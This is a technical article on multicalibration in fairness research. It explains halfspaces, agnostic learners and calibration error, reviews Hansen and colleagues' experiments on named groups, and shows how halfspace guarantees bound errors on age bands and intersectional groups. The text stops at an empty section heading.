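# Multicalibration over halfspaces and the agnostic learners it needs

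## Calibration, halfspaces and the question at issue

Multicalibration is a standard for probabilistic predictions, such as a hospital model's estimate of each patient's chance of readmission. It grew out of research on algorithmic fairness, and it requires the model's probabilities to be right on average within every group in a chosen collection. The collection can be a short list, such as women, men and people over 60, or it can be infinite. Theorists have mostly studied very large collections, while the people who check models for unfairness usually care about a short list.

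Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024), in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, asked whether correcting a model on a vast family of groups called halfspaces also improves its probabilities for the few groups one set out to protect. The correction needs an algorithm called an agnostic learner, which is hard to guarantee in theory, though practitioners routinely build rough versions.

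### Calibration and what it misses

A predictor is a function p that gives each person x a probability p(x) that an outcome y equals 1. In the hospital, y is 1 if the patient comes back and 0 otherwise. The people who receive the same value v form a level set. The predictor is calibrated if, in every level set, the share of people with outcome 1 equals v. Equivalently, the residual y − p(x) averages to zero in each level set. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) gives the example of a hospital risk score, where about 30% of patients with a score of 0.3 should have the bad outcome.

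This is a fairly weak requirement. A predictor that gives everyone the population average is perfectly calibrated and nearly useless. Calibration also allows errors on different groups to cancel. Take 1,000 patients, half of them aged 60 or over, and a predictor that uses only two values, 0.2 and 0.6:

| Prediction | Group | Patients | Readmitted | Actual rate | Average residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
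| 0.2 | 60 or over | 250 | 75 | 0.30 | +0.10 |
| 0.2 | under 60 | 250 | 25 | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| 0.6 | 60 or over | 250 | 175 | 0.70 | +0.10 |
| 0.6 | under 60 | 250 | 125 | 0.50 | −0.10 |

Of the 500 patients with a prediction of 0.2, 100 return, and of the 500 with a prediction of 0.6, 300 return, so the predictor is perfectly calibrated overall. But it understates the risk of older patients by ten percentage points on average and overstates the risk of younger patients by the same amount. If the hospital offers follow-up visits to patients with predictions above some cut-off, older patients will miss visits they should have had. Hansen and colleagues cite a real case of this kind. In 2019, Obermeyer and colleagues found that calibration error differed by race in a system for managing the care of high-risk patients.

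When two groups do not overlap, the predictions are easy to correct by adding 0.1 for older patients and subtracting 0.1 for younger ones. Correction is harder when groups overlap, because changing the predictions for older patients also changes them for some women, smokers and patients of a particular clinic. One could predict the observed rate separately for each combination of group memberships, but k groups can produce up to 2^k combinations. Twenty groups can produce more than a million, most of which would contain no patients.

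### Multicalibration and multiaccuracy

Multicalibration deals with overlapping groups directly. Write C for the subgroup class, meaning the full collection of groups on which one demands calibration, and describe each group by a function c(x) that equals 1 for people inside it and 0 for people outside. The multicalibration error of p is

max over c in C of Σ_v | E[ c(x) · 1{p(x) = v} · (y − v) ] |

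where the sum runs over the values v that the predictor uses, and 1{p(x) = v} equals 1 when x receives the value v and 0 otherwise. (For an infinite class the maximum becomes a supremum.) *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) uses this definition. For a single group, the sum is a version of the expected calibration error, the usual measure of miscalibration, with the group's share of the population as a weight.

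In the table, the older patients with prediction 0.2 make up a quarter of the population and have an average residual of 0.1, so they contribute 0.025. Those with prediction 0.6 contribute another 0.025. The error on the older group is therefore 0.05, and the error on the younger group is the same. The average miss within the older group is 0.1, but the formula halves it because the group is half the population. This weighting becomes important when the protected groups are small.

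Multiaccuracy, a milder requirement, drops the split by predicted value and requires only that the residual average to about zero on each group. The predictor in the table fails this too. But suppose the two age groups swapped readmission rates at the higher prediction, 0.6, so that 125 of the older patients with that prediction returned and 175 of the younger. The residuals for older patients would then be +0.1 at one predicted value and −0.1 at the other, which average to zero. The predictor would be multiaccurate on both age groups, but its multicalibration error would still be 0.05.

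*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017), which introduced multicalibration, makes the same point with a more extreme example. Everyone in a group has a true probability of one half, but the predictor assigns 1 to half of them and 0 to the rest. The average prediction is exactly right, even though the predictor separates people whose true probabilities are the same.

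Their definition differs slightly from the formula above. They call a predictor α-calibrated on a group if, after one sets aside at most a fraction α of the group, the average prediction in each remaining level set is within α of the true average. They measure error relative to the size of the level set so that a predictor can't hide its mistakes by spreading them over many tiny level sets, each too small to matter in absolute terms. The formula above also prevents this, because it adds up the errors from all the level sets.

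Some papers, including Okoroafor's, code a group as +1 inside and −1 outside, which can give a different error from the 0/1 coding for the same predictor. In the table, a function that is +1 on older patients and −1 on younger ones counts the errors on both groups and gives 0.1 instead of 0.05. If c is the 0/1 function, then h = 2c − 1 is the −1/+1 function, so at each value v the average for h is twice the average for c minus the average for the whole population. If the class includes the whole population as a group, the −1/+1 error is at least as large as the 0/1 error and at most three times as large. Okoroafor notes this factor of 3. It doesn't change how error scales with the amount of data, but it would make a direct comparison between papers with different codings misleading.

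### Why anyone would want a rich class

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues begin with the example of a lender. Members of some community S are, on average, unlikely to repay. A learning algorithm trained to increase the lender's returns may focus on applicants outside S, where there is more to gain, and assign everyone in S the same low probability of repaying. If that probability equals the group's average, the predictor is perfectly calibrated on S, but the lender refuses every creditworthy member of S. Listing S as a protected group does not prevent this, because these applicants are a subgroup of S that is not itself listed.

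A simplified version of the example shows the remedy. Suppose half the members of S have true probability 1, the other half have true probability 0, and the predictor assigns 1/2 to everyone. The predictor is calibrated on S. If we add the first half of S to the class as a separate group, the predictor can no longer assign 1/2 to its members. Calibration on both S and the new group requires different predictions for the two halves.

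But calibration on every subset of the population would require perfect predictions, which no small sample can support. Hansen and colleagues illustrate this by taking any imperfect predictor and grouping together all the people whom it gets wrong. The predictor is miscalibrated on that group, and fixing it would require making the predictor perfect.

To decide how large the class should be, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues imagine an auditor who looks at the outcomes afterwards and finds a set of people who did better than predicted. The learning algorithm may have overlooked them, or they may have been lucky. The authors argue that the algorithm should be held responsible for all the sets it could have identified efficiently from the data, and for no others. The class then becomes a family of simple rules over people's features, such as every combination of four attributes or every small decision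 tree. The rules need not mention race or sex. A richer class lets fewer groups go unnoticed, and so protects groups that nobody thought to list.

This protection is limited by what the features record. If the data record nothing about an applicant except membership of S, no rule can find the creditworthy members, as Hébert-Johnson and colleagues concede. Multicalibration also doesn't correct outcomes that result from past discrimination.

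*MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a multicalibration method that Meta runs in hundreds of production models. The paper lists among the method's advantages that the user does not have to specify protected groups.

### Halfspaces

A halfspace is the group of people whose weighted sum of features reaches a threshold. If each person has d numerical features x₁, …, x_d, a choice of weights w₁, …, w_d and a threshold t gives the group

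{ x : w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d ≥ t }.

Suppose the hospital records age in years, the number of admissions in the past year, and a marker that is 1 if the patient lives alone. Take weights of 0.1, 1 and 2, and a threshold of 9. A 70-year-old who lives alone and has had no admissions scores 7 + 0 + 2 = 9 and is in the group. A 70-year-old who lives with a spouse and has had one admission scores 8 and is excluded, but an 85-year-old in the same position scores 9.5 and is included. The group is roughly "frail people with little support". Nobody would write it into a fairness policy, but a predictor could well be wrong about the people in it.

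With two features, the boundary of a halfspace is a straight line across the plane, and with more features it is a flat surface. The weights and threshold can take any values, so there are infinitely many halfspaces. Setting them all to zero gives the whole population, so the condition for the factor of 3 holds automatically. Halfspaces are also called linear threshold functions, and *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) names linear thresholds and decision trees as the richer alternatives to a plain list of groups.

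### The learning terms

A program cannot check every halfspace one at a time, as it could with twenty groups, so it has to search for one on which the predictor is miscalibrated. This search is a learning problem, and the definitions below of empirical risk minimisation, agnostic learning and the VC dimension follow *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014).

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) is a learning method that picks, from a class of rules, the one that makes the fewest mistakes on a sample of labelled examples. Theoretical papers often assume an ERM oracle, a subroutine that does this exactly or approximately, and count how many times an algorithm calls it. Okoroafor's oracle accepts a weight for each example, so some mistakes can count more than others. In the wider machine-learning literature, including the paper by Hansen and colleagues, "ERM" also means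 ordinary model training.

An agnostic learner does nearly as well as the best rule in the class, whatever process produced the labels. Formally, for any ε and δ, a learner given enough examples returns a rule whose true error is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most ε above the smallest error in the class. If the best halfspace mislabels 40% of people and ε is 0.02, the learner may mislabel at most 42%. The learner is called agnostic because its guarantee doesn't require any rule in the class to be perfect. Multicalibration needs an agnostic learner because the labels in its search come from a predictor's residuals, and there is no reason to expect a halfspace to separate those labels perfectly.

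A weak agnostic learner guarantees much less. If labels and rules take the values −1 and +1, the correlation between them is the average of their product, which equals 1 minus twice the error rate. The version that Hébert-Johnson and colleagues use has two parameters, ρ and a smaller number τ. Whenever some rule in the class has correlation above ρ with the labels, the learner must return a function with correlation above τ. With ρ = 0.1 and τ = 0.02, if some halfspace errs on fewer than 45% of people, the learner must return a function that, used as a yes-or-no rule, errs on fewer than 49%. That function need not be a halfspace. If no halfspace has correlation above ρ, the learner may return anything. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that learning a multicalibrated predictor over a class is, up to polynomial factors, as hard as weak agnostic learning of that class, at least for groups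 above some minimum size.

The VC dimension of a class is the largest number of points that the class can divide into "in" and "out" in every possible way. It measures how flexible the class is, and so how much data one needs before trusting performance on the sample. For halfspaces in d dimensions it is d + 1. With two features, a straight line can separate three points at the corners of a triangle in all eight ways, but no line can separate two opposite corners of a square from the other two. In general, any d + 2 points can be split into two sets that share a weighted average. If a weighted sum of features were above the threshold at every point of one set and below it at every point of the other, it would have to be both above and below the threshold at the shared average, which is impossible.

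An infinite class can therefore have a modest VC dimension. For example, halfspaces over 20 features have a VC dimension of 21. When the VC dimension is finite, exact ERM is an agnostic learner, and the number of examples it needs grows in proportion to the VC dimension and to 1/ε². The amount of data needed to learn halfspaces is therefore manageable, but the computation is difficult.

### The question

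Hansen and colleagues ran a large comparison of multicalibration methods, using only the kinds of groups that a fairness audit would name. For each dataset they defined between 10 and 20 overlapping groups from one or two attributes, such as "Seniors", "Black Women" or "Married, Age > 60", and left out any group with less than 0.5% of the data. They then used the same groups for post-processing, which corrects the outputs of an already trained predictor. On tabular data, the outputs often needed little correction.

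In section 6.1, on choosing groups, they observe that all their results concern this matched arrangement, in which correction and evaluation use the same short list of groups. They ask whether it is practically feasible to calibrate on a richer class in order to do better on the simple groups one cares about. For example, one could multicalibrate on all halfspaces and see whether this reduces the worst-group calibration error over the feature-defined groups, which is the largest calibration error in any one of those groups.

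They do not say which baseline the halfspace method would have to beat. It might be the original predictor, or the same predictor after post-processing on the named groups. The second is the harder test and seems the more natural reading, since they raise the idea as a way around the limits of the matched arrangement. Anyone who can already calibrate directly on the named groups would want a reason to use halfspaces instead.

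The choice of measure also matters, because worst-group calibration error is an average within the group, whereas multicalibration error weights that average by the group's share of the population. Dividing the multicalibration error by a group's share gives a bound on the error within that group. Suppose a predictor has a multicalibration error of 0.01 over some class. The error within a group in that class is at most 0.02 for a group with half the population and at most 0.2 for one with 5%. For a group with 0.5%, the smallest share that Hansen and colleagues allowed, the bound is 2, which is uninformative because the error cannot exceed 1. A small multicalibration error over halfspaces would therefore not guarantee a small error within small named groups, even those that are halfspaces, so the error within those groups has to be measured directly.

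In a footnote to the same passage, Hansen and colleagues call it surprising that one can multicalibrate on all halfspaces given an agnostic learner for them, and they credit the result to Hébert-Johnson and colleagues. They add that such a learner takes too much computation to guarantee in theory, but that in practice one can usually build it by ERM without much trouble.

Tiegel (2022), in *Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces from Worst-Case Lattice Problems*, showed that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can be sure of doing noticeably better than guessing, even when some halfspace is almost always right. Exact ERM over halfspaces is also computationally hard when no halfspace fits the sample perfectly, as Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David point out. It is easy to fit a linear rule by a criterion that takes less computation, but this method may not find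 the miscalibrated halfspaces that matter. Hansen and colleagues offer no evidence on whether it does, because they left the halfspace experiment to future work.

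## How well calibrated the named groups are under ordinary training

Calibrating on halfspaces can help the named groups only if the predictions for those groups are already miscalibrated. Hansen and colleagues measured how miscalibrated they usually are, using nine datasets and more than 45,000 runs of multicalibration algorithms. They concluded that ordinary training leaves little to correct on tabular data and more on images and text. Their tables broadly support this, with some exceptions, but also show a pattern that changes how several of the results should be read.

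### The experiment

| Dataset | Examples | Outcome to predict |
|---|---|---|
| ACS Income | 196,000 | a Californian adult earns over $50,000 |
| Bank Marketing | 45,000 | a client takes out a term deposit |
| Credit Default | 30,000 | a Taiwanese cardholder defaults |
| HMDA | 114,000 | a lender accepts a Texas mortgage application |
| MEPS | 11,000 | a household makes at least ten medical visits |
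| CelebA | 203,000 | hair colour in a photograph |
| Camelyon17 | 456,000 | a tissue image contains a tumour |
| Civil Comments | 448,000 | an online comment is toxic |
| Amazon Polarity | 400,000 | a product review is positive |

On each of the five tabular datasets (the first five rows), they trained six kinds of base model: small neural networks, decision trees, random forests, logistic regression, support vector machines and naive Bayes. Naive Bayes treats every feature as independent evidence, so it tends to be overconfident. For images they used a vision transformer (ViT) and two older types of network, ResNet and DenseNet. For text they used DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, and a ResNet.

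The named groups were the ones described earlier. Each had at least 0.5% of the data, a minimum chosen because the algorithms overfit when a group has too few examples. On Credit Default, for example, the smallest group was married people over 60, with 225 members.

They tested two multicalibration methods. The original algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues looks for a group and a range of predicted values where the predictions are off, corrects them, and repeats until no large error remains. The other is a family of algorithms that Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao published in 2023, which treat the problem as a game between two players and need less data in theory.

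Hansen and colleagues divided each dataset into 60% for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing. Post-processing needs data that the base model has not seen, so they held back a share of the training data, called the calibration fraction. They tried fractions from 1% to 100% on tabular data, and 20% and 40% on images and text. Models without post-processing trained on all the training data. They explain in their conference poster that this makes the comparison fair, because someone who skips post-processing can use all the data for training. For each method, they reported the settings with the smallest worst-group error on the validation data.

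### Two ways to measure the error

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts people into bins by predicted probability. The authors used ten bins of width 0.1. If bin m contains n_m of the n people, with average prediction p̄_m and average outcome ȳ_m, then

ECE = Σ_m (n_m / n) · | ȳ_m − p̄_m |.

Some researchers instead use bins with equal numbers of people, as *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) describes. With either kind of bin, the ECE can depend heavily on where the boundaries fall. Suppose half the population has a prediction of 0.49 and never has the outcome, while the other half has a prediction of 0.51 and always has it. If a bin boundary at 0.5 separates the two halves, the ECE is 0.49. If we add 0.02 to every prediction, both halves land in the same bin, their errors mostly cancel, and the ECE drops to 0.02.

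Smoothed calibration error (smECE) avoids the boundaries by averaging the residuals of people with nearby predictions, using weights that fall off along a bell curve. It then adds up the absolute values of these averages. According to *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025), the method searches for the curve width that equals the resulting error, so the user doesn't have to choose one. In the example, the smoothed error is about 0.06 both before and after the shift.

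Hansen and colleagues reported both binned and smoothed worst-group errors, which sometimes disagreed on small datasets. For decision trees on MEPS, the game-based method cut the worst-group binned error from 0.261 to 0.156, but the smoothed error only from 0.166 to 0.155. On datasets with more than 100,000 examples, the choice of measure almost never changed which model was best. The figures below are worst-group smoothed errors unless stated otherwise.

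### Corrections that ignore the groups

The authors also tried some older and cheaper corrections, which adjust a prediction using only its value. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve to held-out data. It replaces a score s with

1 / (1 + e^−(as + b))

and chooses the two numbers a and b to fit the outcomes as well as possible. Isotonic regression drops the fixed shape and requires only that a higher score never receive a lower probability. If four neighbouring scores, with equal numbers of people, have observed rates of 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.6, the middle two are out of order. The method merges them and assigns 0.25 to both. Temperature scaling divides the model's log-odds by a single constant, which makes all the predictions more or less extreme.

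None of these methods can give different predictions to two people with the same score. In the hospital example from the previous section, older patients with a prediction of 0.2 had an actual rate of 0.3, and younger patients had a rate of 0.1. Isotonic regression would leave both groups at 0.2, because that is the correct average. It helps the named groups when a model makes a similar mistake for everyone, such as being overconfident throughout.

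Platt scaling can also distort a predictor that was already good. In these experiments, its inputs were probabilities, and no choice of a and b makes its S-shaped curve return every probability unchanged. On HMDA, it raised the neural network's worst-group error from 0.092 to 0.149. *Measuring multi-calibration* (2025) reports a more extreme case on US Census survey data, where Platt scaling raised a different measure of multicalibration error from 0.047 to 0.41, whereas isotonic regression lowered it to 0.032.

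### Results on tabular data

The MEPS results contrast a model that starts out well calibrated with one that doesn't. Each cell gives the worst-group smoothed error, then accuracy.

| Method | Neural network | Naive Bayes |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.086 / 86.4% | 0.287 / 71.4% |
| Original multicalibration algorithm | 0.104 / 83.5% | 0.104 / 83.5% |
| Game-based multicalibration | 0.076 / 86.4% | 0.155 / 82.8% |
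| Platt scaling | 0.088 / 86.5% | 0.292 / 71.9% |
| Isotonic regression | 0.089 / 86.4% | 0.122 / 83.1% |

For the neural network, the best correction lowers the error by 0.01, which is less than the variation between training runs (about 0.015). For naive Bayes, both multicalibration methods help a great deal, but isotonic regression achieves most of the same improvement without using the groups.

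Results were similar on the other tabular datasets. Support vector machines, decision trees and naive Bayes almost always improved by 0.05 or more. Part of the improvement for support vector machines came from treating their yes-or-no outputs as probabilities of 1 and 0. Neural networks, random forests and logistic regression usually gained 0.01 or less, except on HMDA, where the reported gains were 0.03 to 0.07. Theorists had given some reason to expect small gains for neural networks, since minimising a loss over a rich enough family of them can produce multicalibration without a separate step.

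Logistic regression is a clearer exception than the paper's summary suggests. The original algorithm cut its worst-group error from 0.063 to 0.037 on ACS Income and from 0.101 to 0.040 on HMDA, and accuracy rose slightly on both. Isotonic regression left the errors at 0.066 and 0.087. A linear model cannot easily learn that a feature matters more in one group than in another, and isotonic regression cannot correct this afterwards because it ignores the groups.

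### Why six different models gave the same result

In the MEPS table, the original algorithm has the same error and accuracy, down to the standard deviations, for all six base models, including naive Bayes and the neural network. These models have such different errors that the results should not be identical.

A detail in the appendix may explain this. One of the calibration fractions was 100%, which leaves no data for training a base model, so the algorithm started from a predictor that gives everyone a probability of 1/2. If this setting did best on the validation data for all six models, they all started from the same constant and ended with the same final predictor. The paper does not list the selected fractions, so this is an inference, but it fits the numbers well. It would also explain why the game-based method has identical results for support vector machines, decision trees and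 naive Bayes.

If the inference is right, the fall from 0.287 to 0.104 came from discarding naive Bayes and building a new predictor from the group memberships alone, not from correcting naive Bayes. Such a predictor must give the same probability to any two households that belong to the same named groups, however much they differ otherwise. It is also barely informative. It is right 83.5% of the time, while always predicting "no" would be right about 83% of the time, since about 17% of the MEPS households made ten or more visits.

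The same thing seems to have happened on other datasets. On Bank Marketing and Credit Default, the original algorithm's results are again identical for all six models, and its accuracy is within half a percentage point of what always giving the more common answer would achieve. On ACS Income, its accuracy is about 61.5% for every model except logistic regression, while the uncorrected neural network reaches 81.2%.

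This happened because the authors chose settings by worst-group calibration error alone, and a predictor can do well on that measure even if its predictions barely differ between individuals. Their main finding about neural networks doesn't depend on these rows, since they also plotted every setting they tried on tabular data, and the uncorrected networks were close to the best. But the large gains for the badly calibrated models are less impressive than they look, because isotonic regression on naive Bayes may be no worse than the multicalibrated replacement for anyone who needs to tell individuals apart. A test of halfspaces could have the same problem if its settings were selected the same way.

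### Results on images and text

Multicalibration did better here. The original algorithm reduced the worst-group error in five of six experiments, sometimes by more than half.

| Model and dataset | No correction | Original algorithm | Game-based | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, Camelyon17 | 0.076 | 0.018 | 0.044 | 0.031 |
| DenseNet-121, Camelyon17 | 0.047 | 0.018 | 0.055 | 0.047 |
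| ViT, CelebA | 0.068 | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.057 |
| ResNet-50, CelebA | 0.028 | 0.024 | 0.033 | 0.051 |
| DistilBERT, Civil Comments | 0.060 | 0.043 | 0.043 | 0.032 |
| ResNet-56, Amazon Polarity | 0.094 | 0.047 | 0.081 | 0.078 |

Isotonic regression improved four of the six models. On Civil Comments it beat both multicalibration methods, with no loss of accuracy. Most of DistilBERT's error was apparently shared across groups, so a single curve could remove it. But for DenseNet, isotonic regression left the worst-group error at 0.047, while the original algorithm reduced it to 0.018, which suggests that the errors differed between groups.

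The largest gain, a fall from 0.076 to 0.018 for ViT on Camelyon17, probably came partly from a better base model as well as from the correction. Temperature scaling cannot change which outcome a model rates as more likely, so it should not affect accuracy. Yet accuracy was 96.5% for the uncorrected ViT and 97.3% for the version with temperature scaling. The ViT trained on less data must therefore have been the better model, perhaps by chance, since the results are averages of only three runs. The original algorithm still did much better than temperature scaling, which reached 0.037.

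### What the correction costs

Data held back for the correction cannot be used to train the base model. For neural networks on HMDA, holding back 40% of the training data gave the lowest worst-group error, but holding back 10% gave the best accuracy, by about two percentage points. The tradeoff was greatest when 40% to 80% of the data was held back, which is more than most practitioners would set aside.

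Using the same data twice can avoid the conflict, and the authors tried this on the tabular datasets with mixed results. On HMDA, the original algorithm reduced the neural network's error from 0.080 to 0.050 when it reused the training data, and accuracy rose from 83.0% to 83.5%. On ACS Income, the error fell from 0.058 to 0.040. These results are exceptions to the authors' claim that multicalibration cannot improve neural networks on tabular data, though with so many comparisons a few could be due to luck.

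Reusing the training data worked badly for random forests. On MEPS, it raised the error from 0.082 to 0.221. A random forest fits its training data very closely, so nearly all the training examples with a prediction of 0.8 may have the outcome. An algorithm given only those examples will push the prediction towards 1, which is too high for new people.

Both methods also needed a lot of tuning. The best version of the game-based method used at least 15 different configurations across the 30 combinations of tabular dataset and base model, and many settings made the predictions worse. Trying all the settings for one base model took one to two hours with 100,000 calibration examples. The estimated room for improvement in already calibrated models was only 0.02 to 0.03, so a poor choice of settings can easily cancel the gain. Tax and colleagues likewise give the risk that overfitting will harm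 a model as one reason practitioners may avoid multicalibration.

Halevy, Hou and Badrinath (2025), in *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them ALL*, tried to make up for the lost training data. They predicted income and employment in ten US states over four years, with up to 81 groups, as many as 55 of them smaller than 0.25% of the population. Their most useful technique was mixup, which trains a neural network on weighted averages of pairs of people and of their outcomes. Mixup alone usually made the predictions fairer, especially for small groups. Combined with multicalibration on a 25% holdout, it improved the ratio of balanced accuracy to multicalibration error by up to 14% on average. This suggests there is more to gain in groups below the 0.5% cut-off that Hansen and colleagues used.

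### Other groups and later studies

Hansen and colleagues repeated the tabular experiments with a second collection of groups, such as part-time workers, applicants with a co-applicant and unmarried men, and concluded that most of their findings held, including those for neural networks. Logistic regression was again among the exceptions. On HMDA, the original algorithm cut its error from 0.168 to 0.026 and raised its accuracy from 82.7% to 86.2%. On ACS Income, its error fell from 0.116 to 0.038 with almost no change in accuracy. The neural network's error on ACS Income also fell, from 0.059 to 0.035, but its accuracy dropped by nearly a percentage point.

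MEPS looks much worse with the new groups. The neural network's worst-group error is 0.204 instead of 0.086, and no correction brings it below 0.195. Small sample size probably accounts for much of this. One of the new groups has only 124 members, of whom about 25 would be in the test set. If 25 people who each had a true probability of 0.4 were split into five bins of five, even a predictor that gave all of them exactly 0.4 would have an average binned error of about 0.17. The reported standard deviations do not capture this noise, because the test set stayed fixed while only the training and validation data varied.

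The strongest challenge to the 2024 findings is *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (2025). Jin, Ngo and colleagues found that ordinary training was often not enough on the six tasks they tested. Their decision-tree method reduced the worst-group smoothed error on all six. The table also includes a much simpler correction, a single linear model that aims only at multiaccuracy, which means that the average prediction in each group is right.

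| Task | No correction | Multiaccuracy only | Tree-based method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions (images) | 0.291 | 0.169 | 0.089 |
| Toxic comments (text) | 0.119 | 0.071 | 0.025 |
| Age (images) | 0.111 | 0.048 | 0.021 |
| Income above $50,000 (tabular) | 0.282 | 0.094 | 0.087 |
| Income amount (tabular) | 0.155 | 0.057 | 0.044 |
| Travel time (tabular) | 0.072 | 0.035 | 0.032 |

The two studies conflict less than they appear to. On tabular data, Jin and colleagues started from linear models, and Hansen and colleagues also found some of their clearest gains with logistic regression. Jin and colleagues also used about 50 groups per tabular task, and the worst of 50 groups will usually look worse than the worst of ten. Their results therefore do not overturn the finding for neural networks on tabular data, but they strengthen the case for correcting linear models. Their image and text results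 point in the same direction as the 2024 results.

The middle column adds the multiaccuracy correction because every correction in the earlier comparison that took little compute ignored the groups. On the three tabular tasks, it achieves nearly all of the improvement. It would be a sensible baseline for halfspaces too, since it uses the named groups directly and takes very little compute.

In one fully labelled comparison in the more recent *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration*, multicalibration lowered the worst-group binned error only from 0.0605 to 0.0581. This difference is well within the variation between runs, and Platt scaling did equally well.

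### When further correction is worth trying

Hansen and colleagues recommend starting with isotonic regression and checking whether the worst-group error is acceptably low. The later results suggest adding a multiaccuracy correction before anything more elaborate. Before either step, one should measure the error in each named group on fresh data and record the group's size, because an error of 0.15 among 25 people may be only noise. One should measure the final model, after any fine-tuning. *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (2026) reviews evidence that fine-tuning and instruction tuning can damage the calibration of initially well-calibrated language models.

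A full multicalibration algorithm is worth trying if a named group still has an error that is too large to be noise and large enough to affect decisions. Such errors are most likely with linear, image and text models, and the algorithm is most likely to work with at least 100,000 examples. It usually helps little for a neural network trained on a small tabular dataset. In every case, one should compare accuracy before and after the correction, and reject it if it improves calibration by making everyone's predictions nearly the same.

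## Choosing the class: which named groups halfspaces cover

If some named groups still have errors worth correcting, one can calibrate on those groups alone or on a wider class, such as all halfspaces. Most named groups in tabular data are halfspaces, so a guarantee for every halfspace applies to them directly. Age bands and a few other groups are simple combinations of halfspaces and get a somewhat weaker guarantee. Either guarantee may be too weak to be useful for a small group.

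Write err(g) for a single group's term in the multicalibration error:

err(g) = Σ_v | E[ g(x) · 1{p(x) = v} · (y − v) ] |

If the multicalibration error over halfspaces is at most α, then err(h) ≤ α for every halfspace h, including any named in a fairness policy.

### Named groups that are halfspaces

Suppose the features include age in whole years and a marker for each yes-or-no attribute, equal to 1 if the person has it and 0 otherwise. Many familiar groups are then halfspaces:

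| Group | Condition |
|---|---|
| Women | woman ≥ 1 |
| People aged 60 or over | age ≥ 60 |
| People under 30 | −age ≥ −29 |
| Black women | black + woman ≥ 2 |
| Unmarried women | woman − married ≥ 1 |
| People with all of k attributes | x₁ + … + x_k ≥ k |
| People with at least j of k attributes | x₁ + … + x_k ≥ j |
| Married people over 60 | age + 100 · married ≥ 161 |

The condition for k attributes works because k markers can add up to k only if every one is 1. Lowering the threshold to j gives groups such as patients with at least two of five risk factors. The last row combines a yes-or-no attribute and an age cut-off in a single halfspace by giving marriage a large weight, so a married person qualifies at 61, while an unmarried person would have to be 161.

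Cut-offs on two numerical attributes can define a group that no halfspace over those attributes matches. One example is people aged 60 or over with incomes of at most $20,000. A 50-year-old with no income and a 90-year-old with an income of $40,000 are both outside this group, but their average, a 70-year-old with an income of $20,000, is inside. A halfspace that excludes two people must also exclude their average, because the weighted sum at the average is the average of the two weighted sums. Adding a marker for each cut-off to the data solves this by making the group an ordinary combination of two attributes.

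The way a dataset encodes categories also affects which groups are halfspaces. If race is stored as a single code from 1 to 9, the people with code 6 do not form a halfspace over that code, because separating them from everyone else takes two thresholds. They do form a halfspace if each category has its own 0/1 indicator.

Given such markers, 58 of the 63 groups in the main tabular experiments of Hansen and colleagues are halfspaces. The other five are age bands, one on Bank Marketing and four on MEPS. Image groups are harder to express as halfspaces because the pixels include no marker for eyeglasses in a photograph or for the hospital a tissue sample came from. Hansen and colleagues took these groups from metadata, so the groups are sure to be halfspaces only if one adds the metadata to the features.

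### Groups made from several halfspaces

People aged 30 to 39 are not a halfspace over age, since a 25-year-old and a 45-year-old are both outside the group and their average is inside. But the group is the difference of two halfspaces:

1{30 ≤ age < 40} = 1{age ≥ 30} − 1{age ≥ 40}

The average inside the formula for err(g) is linear in g, so for each predicted value the average for the band is the average for people over 30 minus the average for people over 40. The absolute value of a difference is at most the sum of the absolute values. Adding up over the predicted values gives err(band) ≤ 2α. In general, if g = a₁h₁ + … + a_m h_m for some halfspaces h₁, …, h_m, then

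err(g) ≤ (|a₁| + … + |a_m|) · α.

Adding a yes-or-no attribute to the band does not increase the number of halfspaces needed. Women in their thirties are the women aged 30 or over minus the women aged 40 or over, and both groups are halfspaces.

The group of people with exactly one of two attributes also has an error of at most 2α, because

1{exactly one} = 1{x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1} − 1{x₁ + x₂ ≥ 2}.

Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, used a group of this kind to show how an unfair classifier can pass an audit that checks each attribute separately. In their example, race and gender are independent and evenly split, and the classifier accepts only black men and white women. It passes the audit because it accepts half of each race and half of each gender, but it rejects every black woman.

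The same pattern can occur in calibration. Suppose black men, black women, white men and white women each make up a quarter of the population. The predictor gives everyone a probability of 0.5, while the true rate is 0.6 for black men and white women and 0.4 for black women and white men. The errors cancel within each race and each gender, so the predictor is perfectly calibrated on black people, white people, men and women. Black women have an average residual of −0.1 and are a quarter of the population, so the error on them is 0.025. No halfspace over the two attributes has a larger error, so α = 0.025. The group with exactly one of the attributes "black" and "woman" consists of black men and white women. It is half the population and has an average residual of +0.1, so its error is 0.05. This is exactly 2α, so the bound cannot be improved in this case.

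Parity groups cost more. The people with an odd number of k attributes are

1{odd} = 1{sum ≥ 1} − 1{sum ≥ 2} + 1{sum ≥ 3} − …

with k terms in all. Someone with three of the attributes gets 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, and someone with two gets 1 − 1 = 0. The error on the group is therefore at most kα. Nobody is likely to put such a group in a fairness policy, but it illustrates a useful rule. If membership depends only on a single number, such as age or a count of attributes, the guarantee costs α for each boundary between inside and outside.

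These bounds do not require full multicalibration. *Low-Degree Multicalibration* (Gopalan, Kim and colleagues, 2022) defines a series of conditions between multiaccuracy and multicalibration by multiplying the residual by different functions of the prediction. Every condition is linear in the group, so the same multiples of α apply. One could therefore require a less demanding condition on halfspaces, and it would still carry over to the named groups. The paper also proves that the first condition above multiaccuracy, unlike multiaccuracy itself, prevents a predictor from being overconfident within the groups in the class.

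### Groups that halfspaces only approximate

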